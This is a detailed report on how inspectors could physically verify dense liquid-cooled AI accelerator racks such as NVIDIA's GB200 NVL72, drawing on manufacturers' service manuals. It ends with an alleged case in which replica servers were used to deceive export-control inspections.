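# Physical Inspection of Dense Liquid-Cooled AI Racks

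## What these racks are and what an inspector would look for

An AI accelerator, such as an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU), is a chip built for AI computation and packaged with its own memory. The United States restricts where the most powerful accelerators may go, and several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would also restrict what owners may do with them. Neither kind of rule is much use unless someone can check the hardware. The simplest way to check is physical inspection, in which an inspector acting for the party that wants assurance goes to a data center and examines the operator's machines. The operator is the party that owns or runs the data center.

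AI hardware has become harder to examine. The most powerful accelerators now come in rack-scale systems, cabinets in which dozens of accelerators work as one computer. Metal blocks with coolant running through them cover the chips, and the wiring between the chips is at the back of the cabinet. When the rack is running, a visitor sees a stack of drawer fronts and, from behind, pipes and cable housings.

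### Inside a GB200 NVL72

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a convenient example because NVIDIA and several firms that build the rack have published its parts list. GIGABYTE's version is 60 cm wide, 107 cm deep and 2.3 m tall. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* puts the weight at 1.36 tonnes.

More than half of the rack's height is taken up by removable trays that slide in from the front. *Hardware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's user guide, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, each one rack unit (about 44 mm) high. A compute tray holds several accelerators and their host processors, in this case four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace central processors (CPUs). The 72 in the rack's name is the total number of GPUs. Each compute tray also has four network adapters for traffic to other racks, two more network cards with their own processors, five storage drives,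 and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that reports the tray's inventory, temperatures and faults.

Each switch tray holds two chips that connect the accelerators to one another over links NVIDIA calls NVLink. From top to bottom, the rack has ten compute trays, nine switch trays and eight compute trays, according to *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a conference talk by one of NVIDIA's mechanical engineers. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to the bus bar, a vertical conductor at the back that every tray plugs into. The whole rack draws about 120 kW according to NVIDIA, and 125 to 135 kW according to Supermicro, which sells its own version.

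The copper backplane also runs up the back. Its four cartridges of cable link every compute tray to every switch tray. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) calculate in *GB200 Hardware Architecture* that this takes 5,184 pairs of wires. Each of the 72 accelerators can send 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) a second over NVLink, and one pair carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction, so each accelerator needs 36 pairs to send and 36 to receive. The cables are passive, meaning that they contain no electronics, so a chip anywhere in the backplane would be out of place, but it would be hard to find among so many cables.

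Real racks differ from the reference design, often for innocent reasons. Patel and colleagues described four variants, including a pair of neighboring racks with 36 accelerators each, and expected most buyers to leave out the two extra network cards. GIGABYTE lists six power shelves where NVIDIA has eight. ServeTheHome's *This is the NVIDIA MGX 44RU Manifold for Liquid Cooling* describes coolant pipes for these racks from eight manufacturers at a 2025 trade show. An empty slot or an unfamiliar pipe is therefore not evidence of tampering by itself. Before comparing anything, the inspector needs the operator's declared parts list for that particular rack.

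### The path of the coolant

A coolant distribution unit, which consists of pumps and a heat exchanger, sits inside or near the rack and pushes cool liquid into the manifold. The manifold is a pair of vertical pipes at the rear of the rack, one for the cold supply and one for the hot return. Each tray has matching nozzles on its back. When a technician slides the tray fully in, its nozzles plug into the manifold, its power contacts grip the bus bar and its data connectors plug into the backplane, all in one movement and out of the technician's sight. These are called blind-mate connectors, and their mountings have a little play so that the two halves can align.

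Inside the tray, the liquid flows through the cold plates, which are metal blocks with channels in them, clamped onto the chips. It absorbs heat, leaves through a second connector into the hot pipe, and returns to the distribution unit, which passes the heat to the building's water or to the air. The circuit through the manifold and all the trays is called the rack loop.

Sources disagree about what else the cold plates cover. According to NVIDIA's guide, they sit on the CPUs and GPUs, while fans cool the networking and storage parts. Patel and colleagues, writing before most customers had their racks, reported that the network adapters were under the same plate as the processors. For the successor rack, the GB300 NVL72, Lenovo lists cold plates on the network adapters and switch chips too, with 118 kW of heat going to liquid and 18 kW to air. Whichever account of the older rack is right,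 an inspector would see less bare circuitry in the newer rack, even with the tray open.

### Why liquid, and what it replaced

Patel and colleagues put the power draw of a rack of ordinary CPU servers at up to 12 kW, and that of a dense rack of air-cooled H100 accelerators (the generation before Blackwell) at about 40 kW. The GB200 NVL72 needs about 120 kW. To remove that much heat with a temperature rise of 15 °C, fans would have to move nearly seven cubic meters of air through the cabinet every second. About two liters of water per second would remove the same heat, because a liter of water absorbs some 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a liter of air. The trays also leave little room for air. Patel and colleagues estimated that one compute tray, less than 5 cm high, can draw 6.3 kW.

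The accelerators are packed closely because they are connected by copper cable, which can carry signals at these speeds only a short distance. Norton says that spacing the trays tightly improves signal quality. Optical links would reach further, but NVIDIA estimated that they would add 20 kW to each rack. Engineers who want 72 accelerators on one copper network therefore have to put them in one cabinet and remove the heat.

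Earlier designs were easier to inspect. The H100 server held eight accelerators and four switch chips on a single circuit board, with the links between them printed in the board. A technician could shut down one server, pull it out on its rails, lift the lid and look at all eight modules without touching a pipe, although heat sinks covered the chips themselves. The server was a complete machine, so the rest of the rack could keep running without it. A GB200 tray is only part of a machine. It holds four of the 72 accelerators, and its links run out through the back. Reaching the chips requires opening a coolant circuit, a procedure described in the manufacturers' service manuals.

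With every tray in place, an inspector can still see the trays, their network ports and cables, and the drive bays from the front. The manifold, cable cartridges and bus bar are visible from the rear. Two small switches in the rack connect to the management controllers, so an inspector with access to that network can query every tray for a list of its contents, but the operator controls the equipment that supplies this information.

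### Who might inspect

Export-control officers already make visits of this general kind. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarizes one case from the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips, and in June 2025 Commerce agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean authorities. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, and Singapore is examining whether the company broke Singaporean law (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

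These officers mainly want to know whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Since 19 November 2026 they have also wanted to know who rents the computing power, because of a new US rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule, which requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. Inspecting the hardware cannot show who the customer is, because a rack that serves a Chinese customer over the network has the same parts as one that does not.

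A manufacturer's auditors could compare a chip with factory records, and the manufacturer can cut off supply, as NVIDIA did when it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. But the manufacturer makes its money from the customers it would be auditing.

So far, inspectors working under an international agreement exist only in proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centers, count chips and set up cameras. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also provides for in-person inspections.

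Public reporting up to the end of November 2026 gives no sign that an international regime for inspecting AI chips is operating, and a treaty inspectorate does not look close. The nearest diplomatic agreements cover other matters. Ten states, including the United States, signed a declaration on AI supply chains that month, and News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) mentions working groups but no inspections. The American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Their earlier meetings had produced a promise of better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС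 виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that President Trump rejected any global regulation of AI at the November APEC summit.

### Four questions

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what data center inspectors would examine. For hardware, they would check whether chip identifiers match the declared inventory, which chip models are in use, and whether there are signs of tampering. It helps to split this work into four questions, because a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

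*Are the declared units present?* Counting trays takes minutes, but counting accelerators is harder because an operator could remove and sell some of them, then leave the tray in its slot with its front panel intact. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main purpose of counting is to make sure declared chips do not leave their data center.

*Are they genuine?* The part under the cold plate might be a counterfeit, a weaker chip with a false label, or a stronger chip than the operator declared. The plate hides any marking on its upper face. The alternative to reading the marking is attestation, in which the chip uses an internal secret key to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware (built-in low-level software) it runs.

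An inspector would check whether anyone has added or rewired anything, which matters most where a rule depends on how the chips connect. Scher and Thiergart favor a limit on bandwidth. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal links but have a connection to the outside that is fast enough to answer users' text queries and too slow to join a large training run. In a GB200 rack, each accelerator can send 900 gigabytes a second over the backplane, but only 50 through its 400-gigabit port to other racks. The ports are at the front, where an inspector can count them and follow the cables. An undeclared adapter inside the tray would defeat the limit without changing the number of accelerators.

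*Has anyone altered a chip or its safeguards?* Someone may have changed an accelerator's firmware, disabled a protective circuit or copied out its key, even though the accelerator is in its place, came from the right factory and has nothing extra beside it. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because whoever holds the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Attestation would also no longer prove that a chip is genuine, because another device could use the stolen key to sign as that chip.

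How deeply an inspector examines a rack depends on what they need to find out. An in-situ check leaves the tray in its slot and the coolant circuit closed. Tray withdrawal means sliding the tray out of the rack without opening it. Teardown means taking the tray apart, sometimes destroying its parts. An inspector can count trays from the aisle but may need a teardown to detect a change inside the silicon.

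### Detection and prevention

None of this physically stops an operator from tampering. Scher and Thiergart define verification as gaining confidence that another party is keeping the rules, "typically by detecting violations", and Wasil and colleagues use the word similarly. Their precedent is the seal that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on containers of nuclear material. Anyone with a pair of cutters can open the seal, but it has a unique identifier and shows damage if opened, and inspectors examine it on their next visit.

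Preventing tampering requires a different device, such as the enclosure Scher and Thiergart discuss that destroys the chip when it senses an intrusion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for monitoring equipment, proposing tamper-evident enclosures with routine inspection of a random sample, and "ideally tamper-proofing" as well.

Detection can still deter cheating. If cheating brings a gain *G*, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and the cheat then suffers a penalty *L*, cheating is not worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. This condition is easier to meet with a company that depends on NVIDIA for its next shipment than with a government that doubts anyone will punish it. Scher and Thiergart assume the second kind of opponent, with a state's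 resources.

Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to arrive before a violator has gained a meaningful lead. If inspectors come twice a year, an altered rack can run for up to six months before anyone looks at it. Authorities who learn late that chips are missing can still start searching for them, but if they learn late of a forbidden training run, the operator will already have the finished model, and there may be copies elsewhere.

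## What service manuals show about reaching the chips

The burden of an inspection on the operator depends on how far into the rack the inspector has to go. The best public evidence on this comes from service manuals, in which manufacturers tell technicians what to switch off, what to remove first and which tools to bring.

Lenovo has published detailed service manuals for its version of the GB300 NVL72. Its *Hardware replacement procedures* lists 15 kinds of replaceable part, from blank panels to the coolant manifold, and reserves ten for trained technicians. NVIDIA gives its customers much less guidance. The manual for its own GB200 rack (NVIDIA, 2025) explains how to replace a power supply, a power shelf's management module and a cache drive, and refers customers to NVIDIA's support staff for everything else. The contents page of NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* still listed only those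 three procedures in September 2025. Dell (2025) provides a labeled diagram of the inside of a tray from the GB300 version it sells.

These documents cover the steps from a closed rack to an open tray. Lenovo's guides to a different machine, the SC777 V4, also cover the steps from there to the chips. The table lists the stages in order, using the SC777 V4 in place of the NVL72 for the cold plate stage. The last stage is laboratory work, which none of these manuals covers.

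| Stage | What comes into view | What stays hidden | What must be off | Tools and people | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack closed | Tray fronts, network ports, cables, drive bays | Everything behind the front panels | Nothing | An inspector with the declared parts list | Someone dislodges a cable |
| Rear door open | Manifold, hoses, bus bar, housings of the cable cartridges | Joined connectors, backplane wires, tray interiors | Nothing, for looking only | An escort who knows the electrical and coolant hazards | Contact with live parts, a damaged hose |
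| Tray withdrawn | Connectors on the back of the tray, the empty slot | Tray interior | That tray | Trained technician; a lift if the tray leaves its rails | Tipping, spills, dirty or damaged connectors |
| Tray cover off | Cold plates, tubing, network and management modules, drives | Accelerators and host processors | That tray | Screwdriver, protection against static | Static damage, burns, disturbed leak sensors |
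| Cold plate off | Upper faces of the chip packages | Circuits in the silicon, underside of the packages | That tray | Torque screwdrivers, handles, jigs, fresh thermal material | Leaks, damaged chips, overheating after a poor refit |
| Chip package opened | The silicon itself | Fine circuitry, without further laboratory work | The chip, out of service for good | Laboratory and specialists | Destruction of the chip |

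### With every tray in place

An inspector who is not allowed to stop any tray can still remove and examine some parts. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* let technicians replace hot-swap power supplies and fans while the rack is on. For the GB200, NVIDIA allows a technician to replace any one power supply as long as at least four power shelves are working normally. The inspector can then read the label and compare the unit with the parts list, but cannot look inside, because NVIDIA forbids customers to open a power supply and warns of hazardous voltage. If the inspector suspected a hidden device inside, the practical remedy would be to replace the power supply with one from a trusted source.

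Service manuals differ on whether a drive can be removed while the compute tray is running. In NVIDIA's *E1.S Cache Drive Replacement*, the technician powers down the whole tray before pulling a drive and rebuilds the storage volume afterwards. Dell describes the same type of drive in its tray as hot-swappable. Lenovo's replacement index has a procedure for a "hot-swap drive", but its product guide for the same rack calls the bays "non-hot-swap". An inspector who relied on the wrong document could interrupt a customer's job or damage stored data, so it would be sensible to treat the drives as requiring a shutdown.

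An inspector at the rear of the rack sees mostly casing. A protective metal chassis encloses the wires in each cartridge, and the connectors that join the trays to the backplane are between the trays and the cartridges, where no one can see them without pulling a tray. The inspector could still notice an extra hose, an extra cable or a missing cartridge.

### Taking a tray out

In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, the technician first powers off the tray and disconnects its external cables. Lenovo also mentions power cords, although the tray draws its power from the bus bar. That wording probably comes from manuals for ordinary servers. Only the tray being removed has to be off. Lenovo's guidelines refer to "the corresponding compute tray", and NVIDIA also powers down only the tray it is servicing. The other 17 compute trays keep their power and coolant, but four of the rack's 72 accelerators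 are unavailable, and the operator would have to move or pause any job using them.

To remove a compute tray, the technician opens a handle on each side, slides the tray out until it stops, presses two latches to free it from the rails and moves it onto a lift. The tray weighs 29 kg, and Lenovo names two lift models that can carry it. As the tray leaves the rack, its connectors separate from the backplane, the bus bar and the manifold. The technician then puts covers on the four NVLink connectors and caps on the two coolant connectors.

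The moment before the covers go on is valuable to an inspector because both halves of each connection are visible for the first time, one on the back of the tray and the other at the end of the empty slot. An adapter added to copy or redirect traffic between the tray and the backplane would have to be between these two halves, unless it was built into the tray or the cartridge.

The technician next takes off the tray's inner rails, removes the coolant caps again and drains the tray:

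1. Attach a drain hose with a closed valve to the left coolant connector and put the other end in a waste container.
2. Open the valve gradually to release the pressure and let the liquid run out.
3. Attach an air compressor to the right connector, set it to 25 psi (about 1.7 bar) and run it for about five minutes, until the flow stops.
4. Move the tray to a nitrogen cylinder straight away and flush it with the gas for at least five seconds.
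5. Close the outlet, bring the nitrogen to 25 psi, remove the hoses and put the caps back.

The technician also attaches a tag with the date, time, technician's name, pressure and coolant type. Lenovo does not explain why the nitrogen is used, but filling damp metal channels with a dry, unreactive gas is a common way to limit corrosion. The nitrogen also allows a leak test, because in Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack*, the technician who receives a tray can compare its pressure with the figure on the tag.

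These steps drain only one tray, which is already on a bench. The rack manifold stays full and continues to supply the other trays. Lenovo's equipment lists specify 5-liter containers for a tray and 30-liter containers for the manifold, which holds more liquid. The coolant connectors evidently close themselves when they separate, because the liquid stays in the tray until the technician attaches a hose and opens its valve.

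Most of the equipment is ordinary. Lenovo expects the customer to provide the lift, compressor, pump, nitrogen cylinder, containers and a spill kit. The hoses with the right fittings come in a special service kit. Lenovo's technicians bring this kit, but a customer who does its own maintenance has to keep one. An inspector would need the kit or the help of someone who has it.

The nitrogen pressure in a tray is weak evidence of honest handling. If a tray still holds its pressure, its coolant channels have presumably stayed closed since someone filled them, but anyone with a cylinder and the two hose kits can restore the pressure and write a new tag. Lenovo also warns that the pressure falls with time, so a drop doesn't prove that someone opened the channels. The gas is only in the coolant channels, so a person could open the cover and change a network card without releasing any of it.

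Lenovo uses a tamper label on the plastic bag in which the operator returns a failed tray, after removing its drives. The label can show whether somebody opened the bag in transit, but not what happened to the tray while it was in the rack.

Pulling a unit out of the rack can injure people or damage equipment. Both Lenovo and NVIDIA allow only one unit to be out on its rails at a time, because an unbalanced rack can tip over. Lenovo also requires gloves and eye protection and warns of electric shock from spilled coolant. If any connector is damaged, missing, or has debris in it, Lenovo instructs operators not to use the tray and to replace it with a new one. An inspector who scratches a connector could therefore leave the operator with the expense of replacing a tray with four accelerators in it.

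Under the rule about one tray at a time, the operator's staff may be able to present the same good tray twice if they push each tray back before the next one comes out. To prevent this, the inspector would have to mark or seal each tray after examining it, or lift all the chosen trays out and keep them together.

### Does a returning tray need draining?

If all 18 compute trays had to be drained for an inspection, the compressed-air step alone would take an hour and a half, and nitrogen or refilling would follow. Lenovo's documents do not directly specify whether draining is required.

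The removal guide appears to require draining. The technician drains the tray immediately after taking it off its rails, and Lenovo makes no exception for a tray that will be reinstalled. In the matching step of the installation guide, the technician pumps coolant through the tray until no bubbles appear, then opens and closes a valve to force out the remaining air. Lenovo marks the nitrogen checks as optional, but not the filling.

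However, the removal guide is plainly for sending a failed tray away. Its equipment list includes a shipping carton, and it ends with packing instructions. The installation guide is for a new tray that comes in a carton and is filled with nitrogen. A tray that still contained its coolant would not need filling and would have little air to drive out.

Lenovo's *Remove an M.2 drive from a compute tray* is better evidence because it describes a repair after which the same tray goes back into service. The technician powers off the tray, slides it out on its rails, takes off the cover and removes a small drive from the board. The guide has no instructions to drain the tray, fill it with nitrogen or refill it. Technicians can also take the tray out of the rack altogether, but for that the guide refers them to the removal guide, which includes draining steps.

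So, at least in Lenovo's rack, an inspector can slide a tray out, lift the cover and push the tray back without draining it. Lifting the tray onto a bench and returning it undrained is probably safe too, because the connectors close themselves, but Lenovo publishes no procedure for it. An inspectorate should get the manufacturer's written agreement first. Otherwise an operator could cite the removal guide as a reason to refuse.

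Some versions may not have the in-rack option. Dell specifies static rails for its tray, which normally support a server as it slides into the rack but do not hold it safely when it is pulled all the way forward. Dell's trays may therefore have to go onto a lift before anyone opens them.

### Under the tray cover

To open a GB300 tray under Lenovo's service instructions, a technician loosens four screws, presses a latch on each side, slides the cover toward the rear and lifts it off. Yet Lenovo advertises "toolless cover removal" for the same tray in its product guide. Whether a screwdriver is needed is a small discrepancy, but it is a reason to rehearse on the actual hardware before an inspection with a fixed timetable.

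Dell's diagram labels 21 items in the open tray. Two boards at the back carry the accelerators and host processors, and a single cold plate assembly on each board covers both kinds of chip. Tubes called inner manifolds distribute the coolant. The front holds the fans, network modules, drive connections, power distribution board, an add-in card and the management controller. A second management module and a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, are on their own small boards. In Lenovo's version, the power distribution board and the M.2 drive are air-cooled, so no cold plate covers them.

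This rung helps an inspector check whether anyone has added or rewired something. An extra network adapter or a changed cable would have to fit among parts that are mostly in the open, and the inspector can follow the cables by eye. The rung does little to show whether the accelerators are genuine, because all four are under metal. The inspector cannot even confirm that there is a working chip under each plate without another kind of test.

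To notice a small change, the inspector also needs something to compare the tray with, such as a photograph from the manufacturer or a tray of known origin. Lenovo recommends that customers who want next-day repairs keep spare trays on site, equal to 2% of the order. A hall of 50 racks, with 900 compute trays, would have 18 spare compute trays, enough to fill a rack. The spares are convenient for comparison, but the operator could also swap them in for altered trays before a visit, so the inspector should count and examine them along with the rest.

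Inspectors need to be careful around the leak sensors. Dell's diagram places them at the cold plates and the inner manifolds, and NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists leak detection for both the tray and the rack. Dell's rack controller can respond to a leak by shutting off coolant and power, so a few drops spilled on a sensor might shut down more than the tray under inspection. NVIDIA also tells technicians to let a machine cool before opening it, because the processors and heat sinks may be hot from running.

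### From the open tray to the chip

Lenovo's public instructions for the GB300 rack go no further than opening the tray. Its list of 15 replaceable parts does not include a cold plate, an accelerator or the board that holds them. If an accelerator fails, the customer exchanges the whole tray. This makes repairs quicker, but the operator's technicians may never have lifted one of these cold plates. An inspector who asked them to lift one would be asking for work that the manufacturer does not expect them to do.

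Lenovo does publish such instructions for the SC777 V4. This is a different system, a water-cooled tray that holds two GB200 boards joined by an NVLink bridge and slides into its own enclosure. But it uses closely related chips, and Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* lists the board among the parts a technician can replace.

In Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board*, once the tray cover is off, the technician disconnects all the cables and removes eight named parts to free the right-hand board: a cross bar, the rear wall, the NVLink bridge, a network module, a cable breakout board, a power bus bar, a conduction plate and the GPU cold plate. Freeing the left-hand board also requires removing a management module and a second bus bar. The network module and the breakout board seem to belong to alternative configurations, so an actual tray may have one fewer part.

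The chips come into view shortly before the end of this sequence. The technician unscrews the conduction plate, wipes away the soft thermal putty under it and fastens a handle to the cold plate with eight thumbscrews. Another 15 or 21 thumbscrews, depending on the configuration, hold the cold plate to the board, and the technician loosens them in a set order. The technician then turns the cold plate over and rests it on the cross bar, which has been put back to support it. The board is still in the tray, so an inspector who only wants to read the chip markings doesn't need to remove it.

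In Lenovo's *Remove the water loop*, the technician removes all the cold plates and their tubing as one piece. This involves at least 67 screws and six cable ties, not counting the parts that come off first. The exact total is uncertain, partly because Lenovo gives one group of screws as both 22 and 23. A special bracket supports the assembly so that the tubes do not bend. Neither guide has a separate draining step, and Lenovo refers to "folding" the loop. Evidently, the plates move with their tubing attached, and the chips can be uncovered while the coolant stays in the pipes.

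Putting everything back is at least as delicate. A thin layer of thermal material fills the gaps between the chip and the plate, and the technician cleans off the old layer with alcohol. The tool list also includes a jig and torque screwdrivers. If the new layer is uneven or the screws are too loose, the chip will run hot and may slow down or fail. An operator would reasonably want a long test afterwards and compensation for any damage. NVIDIA recommends a stress test after its GB200 system is serviced. The test takes about 20 minutes for the processors, memory and storage.

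Cleaning also removes evidence. The old layer may show an impression of the surfaces it touched. A fresh layer in a tray with no repair record would be a reason to ask questions. An inspector should photograph both surfaces before anyone wipes them.

Even then, a genuine marking on the package does not verify the circuits inside. The inspector still cannot see the circuits, which in chips of this kind normally face down toward the board. To examine them, a laboratory has to remove the chip and open its package, after which the chip no longer works.

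It is uncertain how far the SC777 V4 figures apply to an NVL72 tray. Dell's diagram shows combined plates for GPUs and CPUs, and an NVL72 tray has its own arrangement of tubes and connectors, so the number of screws will differ. The kind of work is probably similar, though, and it takes far longer than lifting a cover.

### The backplane and the manifold

An inspector who suspects a problem in the copper backplane has to shut down the whole rack to check it. In Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack*, the technician first takes out every compute tray and switch tray, 27 in all, weighing about 675 kg by Lenovo's figures. The technician then disconnects all power, which may take two people because the plugs are tight, loosens 54 screws, removes a support bracket and pulls out the cartridge, with the wires still inside their housing. For reassembly, Lenovo's *Install cable cartridge*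 instructs the technician to follow a fixed order and leave the dust covers on.

Removing the manifold takes even more disassembly. Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* first requires taking out the compute trays, switch trays, management switches, power shelves and cable cartridges, then the bus bar bracket and a drip tray. Next, the technician closes the hose valves, disconnects the hoses from the building's supply, and blows the coolant out with compressed air for about ten minutes. Finally, the technician removes several more brackets and dozens of screws to free the manifold.

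This is the procedure that empties the manifold, and it is very different from withdrawing a tray. In Lenovo's design, an inspector can see a compute tray without draining the rack. But an operator would have a strong case against routine inspection of the backplane, since 72 accelerators would be idle while technicians took the rack apart and rebuilt it.

An inspector can check part of the backplane with less work by examining the cartridge connectors at the end of a slot whenever its tray is out. Over many visits, this could cover every slot in a rack, but not the inside of the cartridges. To check the inside, an inspector would have to rely on electrical measurements or on seals applied before the rack was filled.

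### Switch trays and NVIDIA's servicing claims

NVIDIA says its next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, is quicker to service and lets operators remove a switch tray while the rest of the rack runs. If this works in practice, inspecting switch trays would cause much less downtime.

The wiring of the GB200 rack makes the idea plausible. According to NVIDIA, each of the two chips in a switch tray has 72 ports, enough for one link from every accelerator. Removing one of the nine trays would then remove a ninth of each accelerator's links and cut its NVLink bandwidth from 1,800 to 1,600 gigabytes a second, counting both sending and receiving. A running job would keep running only if the software detected the missing links and rerouted the traffic.

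The manuals for the older racks leave it unclear whether the compute trays can keep working while a switch tray is removed. NVIDIA's GB200 manual has no procedure for switch trays. In Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray*, the technician powers off the switch tray before removing it and prepares the same draining equipment as for a compute tray. Lenovo does not require the compute trays to be off, but it does not promise that they will keep working. An inspector should therefore expect removing a switch tray to interrupt work on a GB200 or GB300 rack, unless the operator can demonstrate otherwise.

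NVIDIA's claim of quicker servicing is also hard to test against documents, because it could mean that technicians can exchange a tray faster or that they can assemble the parts inside it faster. Only faster assembly would help an inspector get from the open tray to the chip. Lenovo's manuals list durations for a few individual steps, such as five minutes of compressed air, but no total for any procedure, so there is no published baseline for comparison.

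### Other machines and newer racks

Standalone servers usually come with more instructions. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* covers opening the motherboard tray and replacing memory modules, fans and network equipment, none of which appears in NVIDIA's GB200 manual.

Lenovo and Dell also publish instructions for reaching the accelerators in such servers. To replace a GPU cold plate in Dell's PowerEdge XE9680L, a technician must remove two top covers, a bracket, an air shroud, a fan cage, the sled that holds the GPUs and the sled's cover. Lenovo's *Remove the rear B200 GPU cold plate module* requires two people and a lifting device rated for 181 kg. Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard*, for another server with B300 accelerators, describes removing the GPUs, with their heat sinks attached, as separate modules. These jobs are not easy, but the manufacturers have documented the steps, which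 makes it harder for an operator to argue that the chips are out of reach.

Vera Rubin continues the trend toward covered hardware. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) describes it as entirely liquid-cooled, including every chip and networking component, with no fans. An inspector who opens a tray will probably see more metal and less circuitry than in a GB300, where the storage and power boards are uncovered. A tray without fans also needs no air openings, so its front panel can be solid, and there may be no gap for a small camera.

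Parker also writes that the cooling loop "is filled once and runs closed for the life of the facility". This claim is about water consumption, and trays can still be removed. In the GB300 rack, every tray returned to Lenovo is first drained into a waste container, and its replacement arrives empty. Vera Rubin's coolant can enter the chips' cold plates at 45 °C and leave at about 55 °C, so an inspector would have to let a tray cool after shutdown before handling it.

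These racks are only beginning to leave the laboratory. NVIDIA (2026) published its technical overview in January, and Roach (2026) reported in July, in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, that a Vera Rubin rack was running OpenAI workloads at an NVIDIA site. NVIDIA also demonstrated 800-volt direct-current power there, whereas today's bus bars carry about 50 volts. If future racks bring the higher voltage inside the cabinet, opening the rear door will be more dangerous, and an inspector may have to request a shutdown just to look closely at the wiring.

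In NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack, the trays stand on edge, like books on a shelf. A technician would still pull each tray out from the front, but its cover would be on the side. A heavy tray hanging from vertical guides may also need support before anyone can open it. In Lenovo's rack, a technician can simply slide the tray forward and lift the lid, but that method might not work in Kyber.

The chips' packaging also affects the upper rungs. Many processors have a metal lid over the silicon, with the model number printed on it. Where a manufacturer leaves the lid off to improve cooling, the cold plate presses on the silicon through a thin layer of thermal material. An inspector who lifted the plate could then see the number and size of the pieces of silicon, which would help detect a substituted chip. With a lid in place, seeing them would require opening the package. But bare silicon cracks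 easily and chips easily at the edges, and the inspector would still see only the blank back of the circuit.

Step-by-step service procedures for AMD's Helios, Google's TPU racks, Amazon's Trainium racks and Huawei's systems do not appear to be public. Google and Amazon run most of their accelerators in their own data centers, so they have little need to instruct outsiders, while AMD and Huawei may give manuals only to customers. An inspector would have to get the procedure from the operator or the manufacturer, and would have trouble telling whether a technical obstacle they described was real or an excuse. A treaty covering these machines would need to require the documents in advance.

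### Procedures written for repair

All of these procedures rely on the technician being honest and wanting the machine to work. The technician writes the pressure on the tag, and nobody else has to witness the reading. Lenovo's tag has no space for the accelerators' serial numbers. NVIDIA's checks after a repair establish that the new part is present and healthy, but a genuine part with altered firmware could pass them. The manuals contain no instructions for photographing a tray, sealing it or comparing it with a reference.

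The manuals also leave open who should do the work. Lenovo prefers its own certified technicians, but accepts others who have the technical information, understand the risks and take responsibility for them. An inspector could meet those conditions with training. If the operator's technician does the work, the inspector avoids liability for a broken tray but has to watch closely, because the technician could remove an added part with the same tools in the same few minutes. NVIDIA's customers need its support staff for anything beyond the three published procedures, so inspecting a GB200 rack in any depth would probably involve the manufacturer as well.

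An inspection would require steps that a repair does not. The inspector would choose the tray shortly before it is powered off, photograph the connectors before the caps go on, record every visible serial number, and keep the tray in sight until it is back in its slot and sealed. Operators cannot predict from the published manuals how long their accelerators would be idle, so someone would have to time the whole sequence on a real rack.

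## What real inspections and operating experience have shown

The honesty that service procedures take for granted was missing, US prosecutors allege, in the best-documented on-site checks of AI servers.

### The replica servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses them of sending servers with restricted GPUs to China without a license. A Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, posed as their end user and shipped servers on to China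 in unmarked boxes. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

Supermicro's compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the servers had already gone to China and that a warehouse rented by Company-1 instead held "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of replicas across all the places where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker put labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes before that visit.

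Prosecutors describe this as "an attempt to pass" the Commerce inspection and have not announced what the officer concluded. The number of real servers involved is also unclear. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official who refers to "hundreds" of diverted servers, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas.

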